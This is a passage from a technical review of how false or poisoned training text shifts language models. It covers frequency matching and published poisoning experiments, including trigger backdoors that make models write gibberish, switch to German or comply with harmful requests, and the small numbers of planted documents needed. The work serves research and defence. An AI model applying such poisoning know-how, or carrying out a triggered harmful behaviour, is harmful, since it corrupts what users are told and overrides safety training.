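The automatic check that Alber and colleagues built does not need a list of altered claims. It compares what a model writes with a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as pairs of concepts joined by a relationship, such as "aspirin, may treat, headache". The check has four steps:

1. GPT-4 reads the passage and extracts each medical claim as a concept, a relationship and a second concept.
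2. A smaller model, trained on searches of PubMed, converts these phrases into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and finds the closest entries in the graph. This lets "lung cancer" match "lung carcinoma".
3. The check looks for the resulting combination in the graph. If it is there, the claim passes, and if not, the check flags it as possibly harmful.
4. For claims with a negative, such as "aspirin does not treat hemorrhagic stroke", the check reverses the verdict. Without this step, it would reject the sentence because the graph has no entry in which aspirin treats that kind of stroke.

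An algorithm compiled the graph, called BIOS, from PubMed articles and abstracts. Removing synonyms left 21,706 concepts and 416,302 relationships.

The check caught 91.9% of the harmful passages (its recall, or sensitivity). Its precision was 80.3%, so about one in five flagged passages was harmless. Its F1 score, which combines recall and precision, was 0.857 out of 1.

These figures overstate how well the check works because harmful passages were so common in the test. The published precision, recall and accuracy (78.1%) imply that about 71% of the test passages were harmful and that the check flagged about 56% of the harmless ones. Flagging every passage would have given an F1 score of 0.83.

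Harmful passages are much rarer in normal use than in the test. Suppose a model writes 1,000 passages and 7% are harmful, the level reported at the lowest dose of vaccine misinformation. If the check performs as it did in the test, it would catch 64 of the 70 harmful passages but also flag about 525 harmless ones, so only about one in nine flagged passages would be harmful.

Many of the false alarms arise because a true claim is missing from the graph. The researchers also tried UMLS, a collection of medical vocabularies maintained by the US National Institutes of Health, but it covered only about 11% of the true relationships they needed. For example, UMLS has no path from appendicitis to appendectomy, the operation that treats it. Checking against UMLS gave a higher sensitivity, 94.5%, but the same calculation implies that it flagged about nine in ten harmless passages.

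GPT-4's extraction of the claims probably causes some of the false alarms too. Judging from the published figures, the check flagged only about 22% of harmless passages when the researchers extracted the claims by hand, although that test seems to have used a different mix of passages.

The check misses other errors because the graph stores only simple relationships, such as "may treat", "may cause" and "contraindicated in". It cannot flag a wrong dose if the drug and the disease are correctly paired, or detect that a passage has left out an essential warning. A newly discovered treatment would count as false until someone added it to the graph. The method also needs a good graph, which many subjects outside medicine lack.

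The check is more useful for comparing two models than for judging one passage. If false training text raised the share of harmful passages by 4.8 percentage points, the share of flagged passages would rise by about 1.7 points. Detecting such a small rise would take about 13,000 passages from each model, too many for human reviewers but not for a computer. The comparison also needs a copy of the model trained without the false text, which an outside tester usually doesn't have.

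### Testing a whole model for false training data

A more ambitious approach is to test whether a model has learned from tampered data without specifying a claim or subject to check. Tian and Rizoiu cite *ToxScreen*, a 2026 paper by Hughes and colleagues on detecting whether a language model has been poisoned. False claims are probably harder for such methods to detect than triggers. A trigger causes an abrupt and unusual change in behaviour, but a model that names the wrong capital could simply have a gap in its knowledge.

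Comparing the internal activity of two models does not solve this either. Churina and colleagues compared clean and falsely trained models layer by layer and found that their internal activity remained highly similar overall. They found a clear signal when they tracked the preference between a true and a false answer through the 36 layers of the 3-billion-parameter model. The preference shifted towards the false answer in roughly the last ten layers, but they could detect this only because they already had the 52 questions to ask.

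## How does the share of false statements about a claim change what the model says?

The simplest prediction is that a language model gives a false answer as often as its training text does. If 10% of the statements about gold's atomic number give it as 78, the model should give "78" a probability of 0.1. Researchers have studied the effect of different shares of false statements on models that had already learned the facts and on models trained from scratch.

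### Why training should make a model copy frequencies

Suppose that a fraction s of the training statements about a claim is false, and that nothing before the answer reveals which kind of statement is coming. The model gives the false answer a probability q and the true answer 1 − q. Its average loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, is

−s ln q − (1 − s) ln(1 − q).

The cross-entropy loss is smallest when q, the probability the model gives the false answer, equals s, the share of statements that are false. This is the only point where the slope of the loss, −s/q + (1 − s)/(1 − q), is zero. With a false share of 10%, the loss is 0.325 at q = 0.1 and 0.693 at q = 0.5. At q = 0.01 it is 0.470, because the model gives very little probability to the answer that appears in one of every ten statements.

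The answer a user sees also depends on how the software picks from these probabilities. At a temperature of 1, it samples each answer in proportion to its probability. A lower temperature, such as the 0.7 used in the medical study, favours the more likely answer. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token.

| False share of statements | False answers at temperature 1 | False answers at temperature 0.7 | False answers with greedy decoding |
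|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 0.1% | never |
| 10% | 10% | 4% | never |
| 30% | 30% | 23% | never |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | a tie |
| 70% | 70% | 77% | always |
| 90% | 90% | 96% | always |

The same model could therefore look unaffected by a false share of 40% in one test and badly affected in another.

The table assumes that every false statement gives the same wrong answer. If instead 60% of the statements are false but split evenly among three wrong answers, each wrong answer has a probability of 20% and the true one has 40%. Greedy decoding then gives the true answer even though most of the statements are false.

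In real training, the text around a statement often gives clues about its source, which this calculation ignores. If the false statements appear mostly on forums and the true ones in encyclopaedias, a model can learn to give the false answer in forum-style text and the true one in encyclopaedic text. A formal question will then bring out the false answer less often than its overall share suggests. The calculation also assumes that the model trains long enough to learn the frequencies and starts with no information about the claim.

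### Overwriting facts that a model already knows

Churina and colleagues used models that already had some knowledge, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The new training text covered 52 facts that most adults know. For each fact, the researchers chose one plausible wrong answer, such as "ball" for the rubber object that hockey players hit, and used it in every false passage. These are coherent errors, which take the same form each time, unlike scattered errors, which vary.

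The models gave the false answer more often as the false share of the new text rose, but the size of the effect differs greatly between two versions of the paper:

| False share of the new statements | False answers, current version | False answers, earlier version |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% | 21–28% |
| 50% | 27–33% | over 60% in most models |
| 90% and 100% | over 55% | 79–91% |

At false shares of 10% and 50%, results differ more between the two versions than between model sizes within either version. The current version's abstract also gives a rate of over 55% for false shares from 50% to 100%, but the same version gives 27–33% for a share of 50%. The steep rise between 10% and 90% appears in both versions and is more reliable than any single figure. The rest of this section uses the current figures from the body of the paper.

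Churina and colleagues do not report how often the models gave these wrong answers before the new training, or after training on true statements alone. They tested their control model only on the general benchmarks. The starting rate was probably not zero, because one model made mistakes on the hockey question even before the new training. It answered "no" when asked whether a puck is the object that players hit, and it chose "hockey stick" from a list that did not include one. Some of the 5–9% at the lowest dose may therefore be ordinary error.

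When 10% of the statements about a claim were false, 8% of the 3-billion-parameter model's responses were false, 64% were correct and 28% were neither. Among the responses that were either correct or false, 11% were false, close to the 10% that frequency matching predicts for sampled answers. The match may be a coincidence, because the model's earlier knowledge should have lowered the figure and its ordinary errors should have raised it.

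The preference score, which is positive when a model favours the truth, allows a closer comparison. Frequency matching predicts a score of ln((1 − s)/s), which is +2.2 for a false share of 10% and zero for 50%. The researchers computed the score for the first token of each answer and averaged it over the 52 questions. The 3-billion-parameter model had these scores at the end of training:

| False share of the new statements | Predicted score | Measured average |
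|---|---|---|
| 10% | +2.2 | about +3 to +4 |
| 50% | 0 | −1.5 |
| 90% | −2.2 | −4.5 |
| 100% | no lower limit | −7.3 |

The measured scores are more extreme than the predicted ones at both ends. This would be expected at 10% false statements if the model already knew the facts, but at 50% and 90% the model leaned further towards the false answers than their frequency justified.

Results vary widely between facts, with standard deviations of about 3 to 6 around these averages. The averages also depend only on the first token of each answer. One question is about the year of John F. Kennedy's assassination, with 1963 as the true answer and 1965 as the false one. If the tokenizer splits numbers into digits, both answers start with the same token, and the score is zero whatever the model has learned.

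The score also differs from the written answers. When 50% of the statements about a claim were false, the average score leaned towards the falsehood, but the models wrote it in at most a third of their responses. Answers that were neither true nor false probably account for part of this gap.

### Gradual learning and abrupt flips

Churina and colleagues describe abrupt changes in the models' answers. A model could switch from the true answer to the false one between consecutive saved checkpoints. Their example is the 0.5-billion-parameter model trained only on false statements.

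A model's answer can switch suddenly even when what it has learned changes gradually. If the preference score for a fact drifts from +1 to −1, the probability of the false answer rather than the true one rises from 27% to 73%. Sampled answers would change gradually over this range, but a greedy answer switches when the score passes zero.

The spacing of the checkpoints makes the changes look more abrupt. The researchers saved most checkpoints a tenth of the training run apart, or roughly every 1,160 steps, with a few extra ones early on. Each step covered four sequences of up to 256 tokens. If each sequence held one passage, a model saw about 90 passages on every fact between two regular checkpoints. The researchers acknowledge that they could not find the exact point at which an answer changed.

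On the same assumption, a full run contained about 890 passages per fact, so a false share of 10% would mean roughly 90 false passages about each fact, and a share of 50% would mean about 450.

When all the new statements were false, the average score of the 3-billion-parameter model fell from +0.5 at step 100 to −4.8 at step 1,161, about a tenth of the way through training, and then more slowly to −7.3 at the end. When half were false, the average was still near zero at that point, reached −0.6 halfway through training and ended at −1.5. It was still falling when training stopped, so a longer run on the same mixture might have produced more false answers.

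The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, also affects the result. The researchers chose a middle value because a much lower one produced less recall after a single pass through the text. The measured curve therefore depends on the training setup as well as on the shares of false statements tested.

Some of the reported flips are also not false answers. Churina and colleagues asked the hockey question in ten formats and list the first answer they counted as flipped in each. Only five of the ten answers call the object a ball. Three describe a hard rubber disc, which accurately describes a puck, one picks "the disc" from the list of options, and one is an unrelated remark. The earlier version of the paper concludes that four formats, including a fill-in-the-blank sentence, flipped at a false share of just 10%. In three of these four, the listed answer does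 not name a ball. The claim that particular formats flip at low false shares is therefore weak, at least for this example.

### Learning from scratch with right and wrong solutions

A model trained from scratch has no earlier knowledge of the truth, which makes it a cleaner test of frequency matching. Krestnikov (2026), in *Compression Favors Consistency, Not Truth*, trained small models of 3.5 to 86 million parameters only on worked problems in arithmetic, factorisation, equations and differentiation. In the main corpus, each of 5,000 problems appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one.

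The wrong solutions contained either scattered or coherent errors. For scattered errors, a program inserted a plausible slip at a random step. In one example, 3(2x + 5) − 4x correctly simplifies to 2x + 15, but the version with a slip ends in 2x + 11. For coherent errors, the solutions to all problems of one type followed the same wrong rule. If the rule is that a(b + c) equals ab + c, the same example always comes out as 2x + 5.

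Krestnikov expected a model to favor the truth over scattered errors, but to have no built-in preference between the truth and coherent errors, which follow a rule. Reducing next-token loss is mathematically the same as finding a shorter code for the text. The model can store a rule once and apply it everywhere, so a rule takes little space whether it is right or wrong. Scattered errors follow no rule, so the model would have to store each one separately.

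### Why comparing two answers exaggerates the preference for truth

One way to test this is to give the model a problem with one right and one wrong solution and compare the probabilities it assigns to them. Krestnikov used this test in the first version of his paper but later found that it is misleading when errors are scattered.

Suppose half the training solutions to a problem are right and the other half are split evenly among nine different errors. A model that copies these frequencies gives the right solution a probability of 50% and each error about 5.6%. The right solution is nine times as likely as any single error, so the model appears to strongly prefer the truth whenever the two are compared, even though it gives half its probability to wrong solutions.

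To correct for this, researchers can list every error the program could have produced for the problem, add up the model's probabilities for them, and compare the total with the probability of the correct solution. On this measure, a model with no preference scores 50% when half the training solutions are wrong. The method requires a complete list of possible errors, which is practical for generated mathematics but rarely for ordinary text.

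In the largest model trained on scattered errors, the correct solution had 59.0% of the probability. Compared with a single sampled error, it had 77.6%, which made the advantage over 50% look three times as large. Krestnikov repeated the test on a second corpus, in which each problem appeared only once, with either a right or a wrong solution:

| Model size (parameters) | Main corpus, scattered errors | Second corpus, scattered errors | Second corpus, coherent errors |
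|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 50.2% | 47.3% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 57.6% | 49.2% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 59.0% | 50.0% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 59.4% | 50.1% |

When the incorrect solutions followed a single coherent rule, the model assigned the correct solution almost exactly half the probability, as frequency matching predicts. The main corpus gave the same result when only solutions of equal length were compared.

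The low figures for small models on the main corpus are weak evidence that they preferred errors. A small model is bad at mathematics and gives some probability to many wrong solutions, and the method adds these probabilities together. Krestnikov checked this by training models on a related corpus with no false solutions. The 3.5-million-parameter model still gave the correct solution a probability of only 64.1%, while the 86-million-parameter model gave it 99.7%.

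The nine-point advantage at 86 million parameters is harder to explain away, but it may also be partly an artefact. The measure counts only errors that the program could have made. A model that has learned that wrong solutions are irregular might give some probability to other wrong solutions, and leaving these out would raise the apparent share of the correct one. Krestnikov recognises that the check on models trained without errors cannot rule this out.

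The difference between scattered and coherent errors also appeared when the models wrote their own solutions. With greedy decoding, the 86-million-parameter model trained on scattered errors solved 52.8% of the problems, and the one trained on coherent errors solved 35.5%. But greedy decoding favours correct answers whenever the errors are divided among many forms, even if the model has no preference for the correct ones.

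### More wrong solutions than right ones

Krestnikov also raised the number of scattered errors per problem, so that one correct solution competed with one, two or four wrong ones:

| Wrong solutions per correct one | False share | Predicted probability of the correct solution | Measured, all problems | Measured, solutions of equal length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50.0% | 56.3% | 57.3% |
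| 2 | 67% | 33.3% | 44.9% | 40.9% |
| 4 | 80% | 20.0% | 36.1% | 31.4% |

The correct solution loses probability as errors become more common. But in every row, the model gives it more probability than its share of the training text, and the margin does not shrink as errors increase. With four errors for each correct solution, the model gave about 64% of its probability to errors in total. If it divided this evenly among the four, each would have about 16%, and the correct solution would still be the most likely single answer, with more than twice that probability.

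These results come from only two training runs per row, with the 86-million-parameter model. Krestnikov concludes that the preference survives more noise, but does not claim that it becomes stronger.

Coherent errors are much more damaging once they are in the majority. A 3.5-million-parameter model preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs when 60% of the training problems followed the false rules, and in 90% of pairs when 80% did. Comparing two answers is fair here because each problem has only one possible false solution.

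If the model matched the frequencies in its training data exactly, its preference would change more sharply. A model that gave the false solution a probability of 60% on every problem would prefer it in all the pairs, not in 72% of them. The gradual rise suggests that the model's estimates vary from problem to problem, so its preference doesn't switch all at once at 50%. When the data was evenly split, the model preferred the false solution in 52.8% of pairs, probably because the false solutions are slightly shorter on average.

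Models also showed no tendency to reject consistent falsehoods in ordinary prose. Krestnikov replaced names, dates and other entities in Wikipedia paragraphs, using the same substitute for a given entity throughout the corpus. With half the paragraphs altered, the models preferred the original version to the altered one in 46% to 49% of pairs.

### Whether the model can predict the error

Scattered errors may be weaker than coherent ones because the false system takes more space to describe, or because the model cannot predict which error will come next. Krestnikov separated the two explanations with an experiment on larger models, from 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters.

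In this experiment, a wrong multiplication result was the correct product plus one of ten fixed offsets. In the easiest version, the last digit of one of the numbers in the problem determined the offset. For example, if the offset for the digit 3 were +4, the program would give 12 × 13 as 160 instead of 156. Harder versions used the sum of two or three last digits. In another version, which no model learned, the error depended on all the numbers in the problem and came from a larger set.

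Krestnikov then measured how much probability the correct answer had against the same full list of possible errors in each version. With no preference, it would have about half. These are the results for the 474-million-parameter model:

| How the program chose the error | Could the model learn the pattern? | Probability of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| At random | No | 54.9% |
| From all the numbers in the problem | No | 54.8% |
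| From the last digits of three numbers | Barely | 48.8% |
| From the last digits of two numbers | Partly | 49.2% |
| One coherent rule | Yes | 49.9% |
| From the last digit of one number | Yes | 43.4% |

The correct answer kept its advantage only when the model could not predict the error. The one-, two- and three-digit versions all used the same ten offsets, so the amount of false material to store hardly changed, but they differed in how easily the model could work out which offset came next. At 3.08 billion parameters, the correct answer had 56.6% against random errors and 43.7% against the easiest selector, so the pattern persisted at that size.

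The experiment is better evidence about predictability than about a preference for falsehood, because a model that is less sure of its arithmetic would also produce the 43.4%. When Krestnikov compared the correct answer only with the error that the program had chosen, the correct answer still had 65.1% of the probability. The training sets also contained different problems, so the models may not have been equally good at multiplication.

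This work led him to withdraw three claims from the first version of the paper. He had argued that the preference for truth grows steadily as the false system becomes more complicated, because models preferred the correct solution in 46.6% of pairs when each type of problem had one false rule and in 88.3% when it had ten. But when he added up the probabilities of all the possible errors, the correct solution's share fell over the same range, from 47.9% to 38.7%. The ten rules had divided the errors into more forms, each with a smaller probability.

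He also withdrew the claim that models rate coherent errors above the truth, because the false solutions were shorter, which skewed the comparison. He withdrew the claim that models of every size prefer the truth as well.

With one exception, the models do not reject a lone coherent false rule. In a separate experiment with a different construction, the largest model assigned 55.6% of the probability to the correct solution when the alternative was one false rule, and the smaller models assigned it somewhat more. Krestnikov does not determine which property of that rule explains the exception.

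### Comparing the two curves

The two sets of experiments cover different ranges of the share of false statements. The table below shows the proportion of written answers that were false for overwriting, and the proportion of pairs in which the model preferred the coherent false solution for learning from scratch.

| False share of the training statements | Frequency matching, sampled answers | Overwriting known facts (Churina and colleagues) | Learning from scratch (Krestnikov) |
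|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 5–9% | not tested |
| 50% | 50% | 27–33% | 53% |
| 60% | 60% | not tested | 72% |
| 70% | 70% | not tested | 85% |
| 80% | 80% | not tested | 90% |
| 90% | 90% | over 55% | not tested |

Nothing made the models that learned from scratch favour the truth over a coherent falsehood, and they preferred the falsehood in half of pairs when half the statements were false. By symmetry, a false share of 20% should lead them to prefer the falsehood in about 10% of pairs. The models that already knew the facts gave the false answer at a rate below the false share at every level tested, even when nearly all the new statements were false.

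Part of that resistance comes from the scoring, which counts an irrelevant response as not giving the false answer. In the 3-billion-parameter model, 28% of responses at the 10% dose were irrelevant. If the same proportion were irrelevant at a false share of 50%, 38–46% of the remaining answers would be false, which is not far below the prediction.

The rest probably comes from the true statements in the original pretraining data. Suppose a model had read 5,000 correct statements about a fact, then 450 correct and 450 false ones in the new text. Only 7.6% of all the statements it had read would be false, so frequency matching over all of them would predict far fewer false answers than the models gave. The new statements must have counted for much more than the old ones, presumably because the model saw them last and close together.

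Tian and Rizoiu's experiments with false capitals fit this pattern. After training on 500 false statements about each country, their smallest model gave nearly equal probability to the true and false capitals of some countries. If the corpus also included 465 correct statements per country, as in their other runs on small models, then 52% of the new statements were false, and the model's near-even split closely matched the mix in the new text.

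For a claim that a model already knows well, the false share of the recent text predicts the model's answers better than the false share of its whole training history, though it probably overestimates how many will be false. For a claim that is new to the model, the two shares are the same. In both cases, the prediction works when the errors repeat the same falsehood. When the errors are scattered across many falsehoods, their total share of the model's answers may be close to what frequency matching predicts, but each falsehood is much rarer, so greedy decoding will usually avoid them all.

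### False shares below 10%

Hardly any experiments have measured what happens when less than 10% of the statements about a claim are false, although many false claims in ordinary training text probably fall in this range. The lowest share Churina and colleagues tested was 10%, and coherent errors made up at least half of the solutions in all of Krestnikov's frequency runs. The vaccine articles in the medical study were perhaps 0.9% of the mentions of vaccines, but that study did not test particular claims.

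Part of the reason may be that small effects take many samples to detect in written answers. If a false share of 1% leads the model to give the false answer 1% of the time, a tester needs about 300 sampled answers for a 95% chance of seeing it even once. At a temperature of 0.7, the false answer is rarer, and the tester would need about 2,100.

Reading the probabilities directly avoids this problem, and could also show whether earlier knowledge protects a model when the share of false statements is low. Suppose the original training data contains 5,000 correct statements of a fact, and the model is then trained on 1,000 new statements, ten of them false. If only the new statements mattered, the preference score would settle at about +4.6. If all the statements counted equally, it would be +6.4. A test that compared several models at shares of 1%, 3% and 5% could distinguish these two cases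 if it included matched controls.

The nearest recent evidence comes from varying the number of documents about a claim, not the share of them that are false. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on 40 false facts, with 1, 10, 100 or 500 documents about each. The model's rate of belief in them was 0.08 with one document per fact, 0.28 with 100 and 0.32 with 500. Some of the 0.08 may predate training. If none of the documents gave the true version, the false share of the new text was 100% in every run, and the difference between runs came from the number of documents.

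## Does the number of false documents matter more than their share of the corpus?

Developers train large models on more text, so a fixed set of false documents makes up a smaller share of the corpus. This protects large models only if the effect depends on that share rather than on the number of exposures. In the largest experiments on this question, which planted a triggered behaviour, the outcome depended on the number of exposures. The answer is probably different for a false claim about a well-known subject.

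### The same 250 documents in models of different sizes

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Each model trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the corpus grew from about 12 billion tokens for the smallest model to 260 billion for the largest. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in each corpus. These documents paired a trigger phrase with gibberish, so a model that learned the pairing would write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

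The researchers measured the effect with perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. A perplexity of 50 means that each token is about as unpredictable as a choice among 50 equally likely ones. They compared the model's continuations of 300 test prompts with and without the trigger, and counted it as a success if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size. 100 documents were not enough to produce the behaviour.

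The documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them totaled 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035% of the smallest model's corpus and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The shares differed by a factor of about 22, but the effect was similar in both models.

Larger models are trained on more text, but they also tend to learn from fewer examples, so comparing models of different sizes doesn't isolate the effect of the extra text. The researchers therefore also trained the two smaller models on half and twice the usual amount of text, which for the smallest model meant 6, 12 or 24 billion tokens. The same number of documents had a similar effect each time, so a fourfold change in clean text made little difference when model size was fixed. In total they trained 72 models, three for each combination of model size, corpus size and number of documents.

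Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a different behaviour, switching from English to German after a trigger. They resumed training Pythia-6.9B from publicly released copies saved at different points in pretraining. Planted examples made up between 0.1% and 5% of the new training data, and the success rate depended on how many of them the model had seen. Copies saved about a quarter of the way through pretraining, halfway through and at the end all learned the behaviour at about the same speed.

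The count is not a perfect measure either. A model learns in steps, each using a batch of examples. When a batch contained more planted examples, it took more of them in total to affect the model. The researchers suspect that the model needs a certain number of training steps that include planted text. If so, a thousand false documents scattered through a corpus would have more effect than the same thousand in a few batches.

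The number of planted examples also mattered more than their share in fine-tuning. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo needed between 50 and 90 planted examples to switch language in more than 80% of tests, whether the training set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The researchers fitted a curve to these results in which the required number grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset size, so it barely increases.

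### Why a false fact may behave differently

Almost no text in a corpus contradicts what a trigger phrase is paired with, so about 100% of the text containing the phrase supports the pairing, however large the corpus is. The model therefore only needs enough examples of the pairing to learn it.

In one fine-tuning experiment, Souly and colleagues trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests only after a trigger. Their clean data consisted of ordinary requests and of harmful requests without the trigger, which the model should refuse. They always used as many refusals as planted examples, so when they increased the clean data a hundredfold, all of the growth came from ordinary requests. The result shows that unrelated text does not dilute a planted behaviour, but they did not test a hundredfold increase in text on the same subject.

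True statements about a claim do grow with the corpus. Take the hypothetical fact about gold, with 8,000 true documents per 100 billion tokens, and two less familiar facts with 500 and 10. If 250 false documents enter the corpora of the smallest and largest models, and the true documents grow in proportion to the text, the claim shares are:

| Type of claim | True documents per 100 billion tokens | False share in 12 billion tokens | False share in 260 billion tokens |
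|---|---|---|---|
| Well known | 8,000 | 21% | 1.2% |
| Less well known | 500 | 81% | 16% |
| Obscure | 10 | 99.5% | 91% |

A model that matches frequencies would give the false answer in roughly these proportions. For the obscure claim, corpus size hardly matters, as in the trigger experiments. For the well-known claim, it would take about 5,400 false documents in the larger corpus to match the effect of 250 in the smaller one. The effect of a falsehood therefore depends on the exposure count when little text contradicts it, and on the claim share when a lot does. The corpus share matters only because it often rises and falls with the claim share.

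The calculation assumes a fixed number of false documents, which fits a single planted set better than a common misconception. When a rumour appears on thousands of websites, a larger crawl collects more copies of both the rumour and its corrections. The claim share then stays about the same as the crawl grows, so more data of the same kind gives no protection.

The estimate by Alber and colleagues that 40,000 false medical articles would be needed to affect LLaMA 2 assumes that the effect depends on the articles' share of the corpus. If it depends on the number of articles, the 2,000 used in Alber and colleagues' experiment would be enough. The higher figure is more plausible for claims that many medical pages contradict, and the lower one for claims that hardly any page addresses.

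An obscure claim still needs some minimum exposure, but it may not have a sharp threshold. In the experiment on 40 false facts, the rate of belief rose gradually with the number of documents, whereas the gibberish behaviour went from no success at 100 documents to full success at 250. Souly and colleagues tested only a narrow set of behaviours and leave open whether more complex ones need more data.

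### False comparisons in a corpus of 100 billion tokens

Zhang and colleagues had tested planted text in pretraining a year earlier, in what they describe as the first such study. Unlike the later experiments, theirs trained every model, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on the same 100 billion tokens. The false comparisons always made up 0.1% of the corpus, so their share and number never varied separately.

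The planted answer to each of the 50 factual pairs was wrong, for example that Mont Blanc is taller than Mount Everest or that a hippopotamus weighs more than an elephant. In the 50 product pairs, the researchers picked the favoured product at random. GPT-4o wrote 50 questions for each pair, with an answer for each side. The researchers used 40 for training and ten for testing. Each planted document was a short conversation in which an assistant gave the planted answer.

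The team then post-trained the models on helpful conversations and safe replies. For each held-out question, they compared the probabilities the model gave the two prepared answers. These questions were new but concerned the same pairs in the same conversational form, so the test shows whether the model still favors the claim when the question is reworded, but not whether it would use the claim elsewhere.

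The models favoured the planted answers more often than clean models did, for both products and facts. Zhang and colleagues call this "a consistent bias" and plot its size for each model, but do not state it as a number. They count an effect as persistent if the models behave measurably differently from clean ones. With 50 pairs of each kind, each pair accounts for two percentage points, so a result could meet this standard even if the models had not adopted most of the claims.

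In one successful case, the 7-billion-parameter model wrote, after all the post-training, that Texas is slightly smaller than California, and gave their areas as 121,500 and 126,500 square miles. The real areas are about 269,000 and 164,000. If the planted conversations gave only the comparison, as the published example does, the model made up the numbers to fit it.

Each claim got about a million tokens if the 100 pairs shared the planted text evenly. The researchers' plan for releasing their models supports the view that products and facts shared one budget. It lists seven settings, and four doses of gibberish and three other behaviours account for all of them, so false comparisons had only one setting. If a conversation had about 50 tokens, a million tokens made 20,000 conversations per claim, and each of the 40 training questions appeared about 500 times. Those 20,000 conversations are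 80 times the 250 documents that were enough for gibberish, and over 200 times the roughly 90 false passages per fact in Churina and colleagues' 10% condition.

Nobody has counted the true statements about these comparisons in the 100 billion tokens, so the claim share is unknown. Few web pages compare Mont Blanc with Everest directly, and the planted conversations may have made up nearly all of the text that does. Many more pages give the height of one mountain or the other, but they contradict the claim only if the model combines them. The models may also have learned the truth less firmly than a fully trained model would. They were trained on about 5% of the text used for OLMo, the public model they were based on, and the largest averaged 51% on eight benchmarks, compared with 63% for OLMo.

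The researchers tested lower doses only for the triggered gibberish, in tenfold steps down to 0.0001% of the corpus, and the effect was clear at 0.001% and above. That result doesn't show how little text would shift a factual preference.

The two studies agree quite well on how many tokens it takes to make a model produce gibberish. In Zhang and colleagues' corpus of 100 billion tokens, poisoning 0.0001% (100,000 tokens) had no clear effect, while poisoning 0.001% (a million tokens) did have one. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, 100 documents (168,000 tokens) failed and 250 documents (420,000 tokens) succeeded. The comparison is rough because the documents were different and Zhang and colleagues tested their models after post-training.

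Post-training removed only one of the four planted behaviours. The models still wrote gibberish after the trigger, in up to 100% of answers, and they still repeated their prompts and favoured the planted comparisons. But they did not comply with harmful requests measurably more often than clean models. This may be because the post-training data contained many harmful requests with safe replies, which directly contradict that behaviour, but probably few or no conversations about the relative height of Mont Blanc. Instruction and preference training is unlikely to correct a false fact that its examples never mention.

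The planted compliance with harmful requests was gone, but when the prompt included the trigger, the models often responded with incoherent text, which the safety classifier did not count as harmful. Zhang and colleagues suggest that more capable models might have learned the full behaviour, so its disappearance in these small models is weak evidence about large ones.

### From 100 to 4,000 false statements about a capital

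Tian and Rizoiu came closer to measuring how much false text changes a belief by varying the number of false statements about one fact. They gave a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters 100, 250, 500 or 1,000 false statements about the capital of each target country, and tested a 1.5-billion-parameter version with 500 and 1,000. The corpus always had 465 true statements per country, so false statements made up 18%, 35%, 52% and 68% of each country's total.

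With 500 false statements, both models still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases (11 countries in each of three training runs). They preferred the false capital on all five wordings of the question in only 10 cases. With 1,000 false statements, they did so in all 33.

The jump from 18 to 33 cases makes the change look more abrupt than it was. The researchers also scored each model's preference for the false capital from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means that the model favours neither. The larger model's average rose from 0.43 at 500 statements to 0.57 at 1,000, and the smaller model's rose from 0.17 at 100 statements to 0.61 at 1,000. The models trained only on true statements stayed below 0.1. A modest shift across the midpoint was therefore enough to make nearly every direct answer false.

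These averages are close to the claim share at the lowest dose (0.17 against 18%) and somewhat below it at the highest (0.57 and 0.61 against 68%), roughly as frequency matching would predict. The match at the lowest dose may be partly luck, because the preference is a per-token average and the models had already learned the true capitals in pretraining.

Because the number of true statements stayed the same, the number of false statements and the claim share rose together, and the series cannot show which of them drove the effect. Other runs in the same study help to separate them. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it were trained on each false capital 128 times, with no true statements about the same countries in the new text, and both then preferred all 12 false capitals. The small Qwen models in the main series were trained on their 500 false statements three times each, for 1,500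 presentations, and still preferred the truth in almost half the cases.

So a twelfth as many presentations had a larger effect when nothing in the new text contradicted them. This fits the view that competing true statements matter, but it is not a clean test because the larger models were trained with a learning rate four to seven times higher and were already tuned to follow instructions. Souly and colleagues found that the learning rate alone can change the required count. Their GPT-3.5 Turbo models needed 90 planted examples at the lowest rate and 20 at the highest.

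A second comparison points the other way, with a smaller effect when true statements were removed. Tian and Rizoiu repeated the dose of 1,000 without the 465 true statements, which raised the claim share of the new text from 68% to 100%. They then used a game in which a fixed program chooses a capital from the model's yes-or-no answers. Beyond the normal disagreement between clean models, false training moved 4.2 percentage points of the smaller model's choices from the true to the false capital, compared with 8.9 points when the true statements were kept. For the larger model, the shift was 1.5 points without the true statements and 3.1 with them. Each run without true statements used a single seed, and the game measures much more than recall, so this is not strong evidence that true statements offer no protection. But it does not support the prediction that removing them makes the effect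 larger.

Raising the dose above 1,000 statements barely changes the answers to direct questions. At 1,000, all eight models in the main comparison chose the false capital in 96% to 100% of direct questions, and the six also trained on 4,000 chose it in 98% to 100%. Direct questions can't distinguish the effects of these doses because the models already answer almost all of them falsely at 1,000.

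The experiment on the Australian bushfires used far fewer false statements. The main runs used 100 passages, or 1.8% of the new tokens. In one further run with 25 passages, or 0.4% of the tokens, the model asserted arson arrests in 6 of 12 answers, compared with 5 of 12 in the matching run with 100 passages and 1 of 12 in each control. Four times as many passages made no visible difference, but the main runs varied from 2 to 8 of 12 with the random seed alone, so one run can't establish how the effect changes with the number of passages. The result suggests that a couple of dozen passages on a subject the model knows little about can have an effect when they arrive in a short burst of training.

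### When more clean text strengthens a planted behaviour

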